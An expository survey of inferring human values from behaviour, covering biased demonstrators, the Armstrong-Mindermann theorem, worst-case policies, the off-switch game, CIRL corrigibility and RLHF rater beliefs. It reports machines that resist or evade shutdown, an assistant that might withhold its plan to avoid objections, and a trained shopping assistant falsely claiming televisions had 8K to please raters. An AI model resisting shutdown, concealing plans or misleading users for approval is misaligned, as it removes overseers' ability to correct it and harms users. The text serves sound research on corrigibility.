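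Another walker chooses the donut store twice and the café once. A learner whose model leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. That isn't much better than even odds, which seems right for three meals that allow several explanations. The figure also depends on the learner's prior assumptions, and rises if the learner starts with a lower probability of large random errors.

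To check such inferences, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two kinds of route. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The learner's explanations therefore match how people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour. This is useful evidence if ordinary judgements are roughly right, but the experiment couldn't test whether they are.

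More recent work models bias in more detail. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver attends to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. The driver weighs how much each object matters for the plan against the effort of attending to it, and may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object, such as ice. The researchers recovered the strength of the habits for ice and traffic cones fairly well from simulated trips. Habits for parked cars were harder to recover, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them whatever their habits.

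The researchers gave the learner the drivers' reward, so it had to infer only the drivers' biases. This is the reverse of the usual problem, in which the learner assumes the bias and infers the reward. They left the problem of inferring both together for future work.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) infer both preferences and decision-making flaws, with language models as the demonstrators. The models played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. A player who looks selfish in such a game may not be thinking ahead. The learner therefore estimates how much the player cares about each outcome jointly with its discounting, its tendency to plan only one step ahead, its habit of repeating moves and its random lapses.

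This predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and what the learner inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. Abels and colleagues had also instructed the models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities, and the inferred preferences broadly matched these instructions. When the demonstrators are people, we have no such instructions to check against, so we usually have to judge such a method by its predictions.

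### Inferring beliefs as well

Allowing for false beliefs widens the model further. For the woman who walked to a closed café, coffee is worth 3 and the walk −1. A learner that assumed she knew the café was closed concluded that she likes walking. Suppose instead that the learner doesn't know q, the probability she gave to the café being open. She sets off if qv + w ≥ 0, where v is the value of the coffee and w the value of the walk. The true pair is back in the set of possible utilities, since it fits any q of at least 1/3. But the set now contains every pair for which coffee she was sure of getting would have justified the walk, and every pair for which she enjoys the walk anyway.

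Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists deal with this problem. In the earlier example with 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour already gave too few numbers to determine the rewards. If the learner must also infer what the person expects each action to lead to, that adds 270 unknowns, with nine free probabilities for each of the 30 state-action pairs.

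The usual remedy is to fix one part of the model using outside knowledge. In some settings, we can reasonably assume the reward. For example, a professional tennis player wants to win the game, so we can infer from the direction of their serves how likely they think each kind of serve is to succeed. In the café example, a learner that already knew the values 3 and −1 could infer from the walk that q was at least 1/3.

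Economists often assume rational expectations instead, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The learner can then estimate those beliefs from what actually happens. For the woman who found the café closed, this is the assumption that excluded her true utility.

A third approach is to assume the reward for one action in every state, as we did when we told the observer that waiting has no immediate effect on Alice's utility. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give the wrong rewards and predictions for new conditions.

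Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biased beliefs leave no trace in behaviour. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and gradually learns to favour those that seem to succeed most often. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose the person mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to succeed 70% of the time. An accurate person whose options really succeed at the rates the first person perceives would make any given sequence of choices with the same probability as the first person, so an observer can't tell the two apart, however long they watch. By the same result, someone who took every success for a failure and vice versa would learn to favour the worst option, and would behave just like an accurate person for whom that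 option was the best.

Intervening can help with some biases. Suppose the observer makes one option fail many times in a row while the person keeps choosing it. An accurate person then wants to give it up. Someone who is already confident that the option is good, and has a strong enough confirmation bias, perceives most of the failures as successes and sticks with it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures the observer needs to distinguish the two with a given reliability. But the test depends on which bias the observer has in mind. It can't distinguish an accurate person from one who sometimes overlooks successes but always notices failures, because both react to a run of failures in the same way.

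### Allowing any behavioural model

At the extreme, the learner could assume nothing about how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any reward and any policy, some behavioural model maps the reward to the policy. The proof takes one line, since we can choose the model that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. Without assumptions to exclude such models, no utility is ruled out, including the true one, so observing the person teaches the learner nothing about what they value.

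Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't help. They then ask whether the learner could prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit. To measure simplicity, they use the length of the shortest computer program that describes a behavioural model together with a reward. Three absurd explanations do very well by this standard:

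- The person cares about nothing and would behave this way whatever they valued.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and has the copying reward we met earlier.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for doing exactly what they do.

The three absurd explanations are simple, in that they are almost as short as any explanation that fits can be. Any such explanation lets us compute the policy by applying its behavioural model to its reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd explanation is only slightly longer than that description, because it consists of the policy plus a short instruction.

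A fourth explanation is more troubling because its details look less absurd. It starts with the true account of Alice, in which she values the paper at 5 and is naive about her present bias, but reverses the sign of every reward, so that working is pleasant and finishing the paper is bad for her. It then assumes that she reverses all the signs again before choosing. This Alice behaves exactly like the real one, and describing her takes only two extra minus signs. An assistant that accepted this account would try to stop her from finishing the paper.

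These results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can briefly express steps such as "reverse the sign". They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account of someone has to record which of their actions were mistakes and how serious each one was, and the policy doesn't contain this information. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of people's values would have to specify how much of each price to attribute to this bias.

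Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simpler explanations would not be enough to identify the true utility. The sign-reversed explanation would still be about as short as the true one, so the learner would have no good reason to choose between a person's values and their exact opposite.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, explains why this matters more for values than for physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish this theory from general relativity, so an engineer can safely use either. Two accounts of someone's values can also make identical predictions, yet lead to very different results if a machine acts on them. A reply to the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking the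 coffee is a mistake, and a machine acting on that account would help the person drink less. On another, avoiding heroin is the mistake, since the person would want more after trying it.

The theorem is useful even though nobody would use a learner that considers every possible behavioural model. It shows that whatever a learner infers about values from behaviour depends on the models it excludes. The practical question is where to find good reasons for excluding them.

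### Tasks with known rewards

One source is a set of tasks where we already know what the person wants. The learner can learn from these how the person chooses, then apply that model to tasks where the person's values are unknown.

Suppose Alice also has to fill in a form, with the same nine days and the same costs, and we know the form is worth 3 to her. She never fills it in, but she does write her paper on the last day. If she has the same bias in both tasks, the paper must be worth more than 3 to her. The learner can conclude this without knowing b, and 3 is a tighter lower limit than the earlier 1.9.

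The conclusion depends on her having the same bias in both tasks. Suppose she gives later benefits a weight of 0.3 when she faces a form and 0.5 when she faces a paper, and that the paper is worth only 2.9 to her. She would still skip the form and write the paper, and the learner would again conclude that the paper is worth more than 3. The extra information narrows the set of values the learner considers possible, but the assumption that her bias is the same in both tasks excludes the true value from that set.

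*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach with simulated demonstrators. They moved through 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some were rational, some discounted the future in a naive or sophisticated way, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise. From 7,000 grids with known rewards, a neural network learned how a demonstrator planned. It then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids.

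The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward this earned. Across all the demonstrators, the share was 89.5% with the network that had learned from known rewards. It was 79.7% when the researchers instead trained the network to model behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, and 67.0% when they trained it to model behaviour as perfect.

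In a second method, the learner isn't given any known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a rational planner, then adjusts its model of the planner and its reward estimates together until they fit the demonstrations. This method earned 86.4%. Without the rational starting point, it earned only 2.6%.

The results for a perfectly rational demonstrator show that predicting its moves well can reveal little about its values. The second column of figures shows how often each learner correctly predicted the demonstrator's next move after the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same.

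| What the learner had | Share of maximum reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards in some tasks | 87% | 62% |
| A near-rational starting point | 86–89%, depending on the training method | 63–64% |
| Neither, with planner and rewards fitted together | 3% | 72% |
| An exact rational planner instead of a network | 98% | 26% |

The learner that inferred the rewards least accurately predicted behaviour best, and the one that inferred them most accurately predicted it worst. Several moves are often equally good, which partly explains the low prediction scores. Even so, anyone choosing between these learners by their predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can happen in principle, and it happened here in an ordinary experiment.

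The last row also shows that flexibility has a drawback besides ambiguity. A neural network plans only approximately, and this error reduced the reward it earned from 98% to about 87%. The exact planner did better than the network on biased demonstrators, as long as they weren't noisy. With naive discounters, for example, the exact planner earned 96% despite wrongly treating them as rational, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 91%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality can work here because the learner can infer the best square from a demonstrator that eventually reaches it, and then only has to go there and stay. With noisy discounters, however, the exact planner earned 48% and the network 98%.

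Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need a middle way between fixed assumptions and pure learning from data, at least until neural networks can plan more accurately. All their demonstrators were simulated, and each planned the same way in every grid. The researchers think real people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Alice did with her form.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

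The 2.6% result suggests that assuming near-rationality is useful even when the assumption is vague. The assumption rules out both the sign-reversed Alice, who does almost the worst she can by her own supposed values, and the Alice who gets −1 for everything she does.

But it can't do much more than that. It doesn't help us choose between R = 2 and R = 5 for Alice, since her delay loses her 0.8 in either case. It also counts against the true explanation when someone's mistakes are serious. Carl did badly by his own values when he never wrote his paper, and a learner that prefers the most rational explanation will conclude that he didn't care about it. Inferring values accurately matters most in cases like Carl's, because people who already do well by their own standards need less help.

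### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Near-rationality is a normative assumption, and no record of behaviour can establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

We constantly judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and our judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we do this well. Since their theorem applies to people as well as machines, they infer that we must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that we didn't learn from observation alone. If researchers could identify these assumptions, they could build them into a learner.

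This seems the most promising way out, but people's judgements vary. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about their own values. Anyone building a learner that copied human judgements would have to decide whose to use, and under what conditions.

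Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem. If she says that she cares about the paper, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and a learner could explain it as politeness. To give it more weight than her eight days of waiting, the learner must assume that in such matters her words are a better guide to her values than her delays. This assumption is often sensible, but if it is wrong, it can exclude the true utility.

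Normative assumptions matter even when the learner has measured everything else. Suppose the experiments with different costs have established that b = 0.5 and R = 5, so the learner can predict exactly what Alice will do. If her long-run view represents her interests, working on day 1 is worth 4 to her and working on day 9 only 3.2, so an assistant should help her start at once. But someone who thinks people worry too much about the future might say that her interests on day 1 include the half weight she gives to everything later. Working on day 1 is then worth −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, and working on day 9 is worth half of 3.2, or 1.6. An assistant that wanted to do what was best for her on day 1, and had only these two options, would let her wait.

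## What a system that acts on inferred values can rely on

Suppose Alice has an assistant that manages her calendar. On the morning of day 2, after her first wait, it can either cancel the paper, which leaves her with 0, or keep the paper open and clear the day so that she writes it, which gives her R − 1.1.

If the assistant assumes that Alice maximises utility exactly, it infers from her wait that R is at most 1. For every such value, writing the paper today would leave her at least 0.1 worse off than cancelling. Interrupting her to ask would lower her utility by 0.05, and no answer the assistant considers possible would change its decision, so it cancels without asking. Alice gets nothing, although she would have gained 4 by working on day 1 and could still have gained 3.9 by working today.

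A less certain assistant might assign a 10% chance that the paper is worth 5 and a 90% chance that it is worth 0. If it had to guess, it would also cancel, since writing today brings 0.1 × 3.9 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.6 on average. But if it asks and Alice answers truthfully, it can keep the paper open exactly when she wants it. Asking is therefore worth 0.1 × 3.9 − 0.05 = 0.34, so this assistant asks and learns that R is 5.

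### Choosing for the worst case

A machine can also choose cautiously without using probabilities. For each action, it finds the lowest value that any utility in the set gives it, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. If the true utility is in the set, the person gets at least that value, even if the machine never identifies the true utility.

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to sequential problems, assuming that an expert's behaviour is within ε of the best possible under the true reward. In its example, the expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are possible, so the machine takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90, whereas copying the expert could yield only 70. The method also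 works in new environments, provided the same features determine the reward there.

Suppose the designers had set ε at 15 and considered only these two rewards. Under the reward that makes the top route worth 70, the expert falls short by 20, so the machine discards that reward. It then takes the top route with a guarantee of 100, but the person gets only 70 if the discarded reward is the true one.

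Even when the set contains the true utility, this rule can be too cautious. If Alice's assistant allows for present bias, it learns nothing about R from her first wait. Writing today could leave her 1.1 worse off and cancelling can't leave her any worse off, so the assistant cancels. This guarantees that she won't end up below 0, but the guarantee does little for her.

The assistant could instead minimise the most Alice might lose compared with the best available action. It would then ask, even if R has no upper limit, because she could lose any amount if it cancels, at most 1.1 if it writes today, and at most 0.05 if it asks. In other problems, this rule can fail to identify which action to choose. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that in some problems every policy has an infinite worst-case loss unless the designers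 limit the size of the rewards. The table gives Alice's largest possible loss from each action for two ranges of R, and her actual loss.

| | Cancel | Write today | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| R between 0 and 10 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| R between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Her actual R of 5 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.05 |

An assistant that still considers values up to 10 possible asks her before cancelling, but one that has ruled out every value above 1 calculates that cancelling can't leave her worse off, so it cancels without asking.

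### Machines that defer because they are uncertain

Some researchers hope to make machines safe by having them treat human values as unknown. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. The machine tries to maximise this reward while inferring it from the person's behaviour. It should then have a reason to accept corrections, because they are evidence about the reward.

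*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works this out for a machine that is uncertain of its plan's value U to the person. The machine can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance that the plan is worth 2 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once yields 0.8 on average. A rational person would stop the plan only when it is bad, so deferring to that person by proposing the plan first yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, a gain of 0.4. In general, if the person is rational, deferring never lowers the expected value, and it raises it whenever the machine thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

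If the machine is certain that the plan is worth 2, it gains nothing by deferring to a rational person. If it estimates that the person would mistakenly stop the plan one time in ten, deferring has an expected value of only 1.8, so it prefers to act without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

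They also give a formula for the value of deferring when the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrides what the machine would have done on its own. The first term is the benefit of decisions that track the plan's value, and the second is the loss the overrides would cause if they were random. As σ shrinks to zero, only the loss remains.

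Later work also shows that a machine's deference depends on its uncertainty about what the person wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of bounded rationality, that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

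But the machine has to be uncertain about whether its plan is best. Alice's assistant may not know where R lies between 0 and 1 and still be sure that cancelling is best. If it told her its plan and she objected, it would have to treat her objection as a mistake, because keeping the paper open makes her worse off under every utility it considers. If it expects such mistakes, it has a reason not to tell her.

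Designers can't solve this simply by making the machine less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the machine's model is wrong

The argument for deference assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error can make them wrong. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the machine believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

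The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no instruction can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because each yields at most 2.

An off switch doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from shutting down. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. This gives a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

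Carey therefore recommends relying on one small, verified shutdown module rather than on a perfect prior and reward model. This seems sound, since such a module would stop Alice's assistant whatever the assistant had inferred about R. But Carey also shows that a faulty machine may avoid the situations in which the module works, if it can, and that rewarding a machine for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong.

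*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on them. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, inferring preferences works better on average. But if the model leaves out features the person cares about, the inferring robot obeys too rarely and can do worse than one that always follows orders. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient and still learns to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a more complex model.

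They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If they often would not have, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others. But it detects only orders that no preferences in the robot's model can explain. It would miss a biased person whose every order is best under some wrong utility, such as the shopper who overrated snacks.

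People's biases raise another objection. The forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out that the framework assumes people know their own values and act rationally, apart from a specific kind of noise. It describes a machine that can manipulate someone, for example with propaganda, into pursuing one goal instead of another. If the machine treats the person's later behavior as rational evidence of their values, it can choose the goal that is easier to satisfy and then create the evidence for it.

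A commenter asked whether this was really a deal breaker, since we can't expect a machine to work out what a person wants if the person is irrational or can't work it out themselves. The author replied that the problem was fundamental. The commenter is right about people whose wishes are unsettled, because there may be nothing definite for a machine to find. But Alice knows what her paper is worth to her, and her assistant fails to find out because its model implies that asking her is pointless.

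Spizzirri (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Specification Trap*. An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function and uses interaction only to estimate it, which Spizzirri argues is itself a normative commitment. The machine's uncertainty about which utility function the person has doesn't extend to the assumptions that produced its list of candidates.

### A wrong prior can also block correction

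A machine can ignore correction even when the true utility is among its candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

The person wants A, so she puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. Someone who wanted A would always put a block at the side, while someone who wanted B would do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is p, Bayes' rule raises it to

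p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

This is below one half whenever p is below one third. A robot that starts at 20% ends up at 33%, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put her own block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed B, so she has no way to get shape A.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot treats her move as a deliberate signal. It models her as someone who anticipates how the simpler robot would respond. Such a person would start on top if she wanted B, because that move leaves no doubt about her goal. A block at the side must therefore mean A, so the robot assigns A a probability of 1 even if its prior was only 1%. Signalling takes her no extra work, since either move helps to build the shape it stands for.

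Earlier critics worried that this kind of robot depends too heavily on people actually signaling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it is more responsive to people in any case, which gives them more control. This helps someone who knows how the robot interprets her moves. But if someone wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot, which would be a good move if she were working alone, the robot immediately rules out B and builds A.

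### Training on human comparisons

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a learner fits a reward to their choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well. The learner needs a model of how people compare outputs, and people's false beliefs can mislead it as they can when it learns from demonstrations.

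*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies what raters believe about the system's abilities. In a simplified version of one of its examples, a system chooses between a safe move worth 0 and a risky move. The risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, depending on what the system does next. A rater sees only the first move. If she thinks the system would lose 70% of the time after the risky move, she expects −0.4 from it and prefers the safe one.

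Suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator judges each move by the best outcome that could follow. It then concludes that a win is worth no more than 0, which rules out the true value of 1. If the learner allows for random error and the demonstrator keeps making the same choice, a value below 0 will still fit best. The trained system will avoid the risky move even if it is skilled enough to win every time.

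Dandekar and colleagues used simulated raters to test how beliefs about a system's random moves affect its score on a grid with a goal and two cliffs. A system that never moved at random scored 7.92 on average when the raters knew this, but 3.47 when they thought it moved at random half the time. A system that did move at random half the time scored −7.36 with raters who knew this. With raters who thought it never did, it learned to walk too close to the cliffs and scored −8.45. But accurate beliefs didn't always produce the best score. A system that moved at random 10% of the time scored 1.47 with raters who knew this and 3.11 with raters who thought it never did.

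Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with people. Some participants first watched a self-driving car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. All of them then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more careful. Those who had seen the crashes chose the careful clips more often (46 people per group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. Still, everyone compared the same clips, so a learner that ignored the raters' beliefs would infer different values from the two groups. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current system's behavior before they start rating.

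Raters can also be wrong about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. So she prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. If the learner assumes that she knows how the grid works, it infers that she values the left edge for its own sake. Similarly, a chess player who prefers clips in which the opponent loses a queen may value the capture only as a way to win.

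One remedy is to estimate separately the reward a person gives to what happens in a clip and the value they expect after it ends. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two people had the same goal, but one of them believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same place speeds this up, because the expected future value is then the same for both and cancels out.

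Sometimes the system being trained causes the false beliefs itself. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers and raters. Buying a product that lacked a required feature had a utility of −1. When the raters judged the advice before learning how the purchase turned out, their satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the customers' average utility fell below zero, the utility of buying nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did.

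In this case, collecting more ratings makes things worse, because the assistant gets better at producing the optimism that raters reward. Liang and colleagues instead showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement. Utility then rose during training and ended above zero. In an online study with real people, this method improved both utility and satisfaction.

It can be hard to tell whether raters have made a mistake. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated car to choose what to do in unavoidable collisions. The rule was to minimise casualties. A system trained partly on human comparisons followed this rule in 42.5% of test cases. It often chose self-sacrifice instead, which the raters had favoured. Without the human feedback, it followed the rule in 90.3% of cases.

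Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the system had learned a coherent but wrong objective. But the study had only two raters, and the version without feedback trained on a reward designed for the task, so its success isn't surprising. The raters may also have sincerely rejected the rule. In that case, the system departed from the rulebook without misunderstanding what they valued.

### When copying is enough

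An assistant that does what Alice would have done herself waits until day 9 and then writes the paper, which brings her 3.2. That is less than the 3.9 she could have had by working on day 2, but much more than the 0 she gets from the assistant that inferred R ≤ 1 and cancelled. If a machine faces the same situations as the person, and the person's behaviour is good enough, copying is safer than acting on a utility that might be wrong. A wrong utility is also harmless if the machine uses it only to reproduce that behaviour.

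A machine that only copies a person can't do better than that person. Milli and colleagues show that the quality of an obedient robot's orders limits its results, and that in the long run a robot with a correct model gains most from disobeying the least rational people. To do so, it has to tell people's mistakes from their wishes. If its model treats the mistakes as wishes, a more skilled robot only pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

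Copying also gives no guidance in situations the person has never faced. Suppose that on day 2 a ghostwriter offers Alice a finished paper at a cost of 1 to her. She should accept, because she would get 3.9, whereas otherwise she would put the work off until day 9 and get 3.2. An assistant that copies her has no earlier response to copy. The assistant that has ruled out every R above 1 turns the offer down without asking her.
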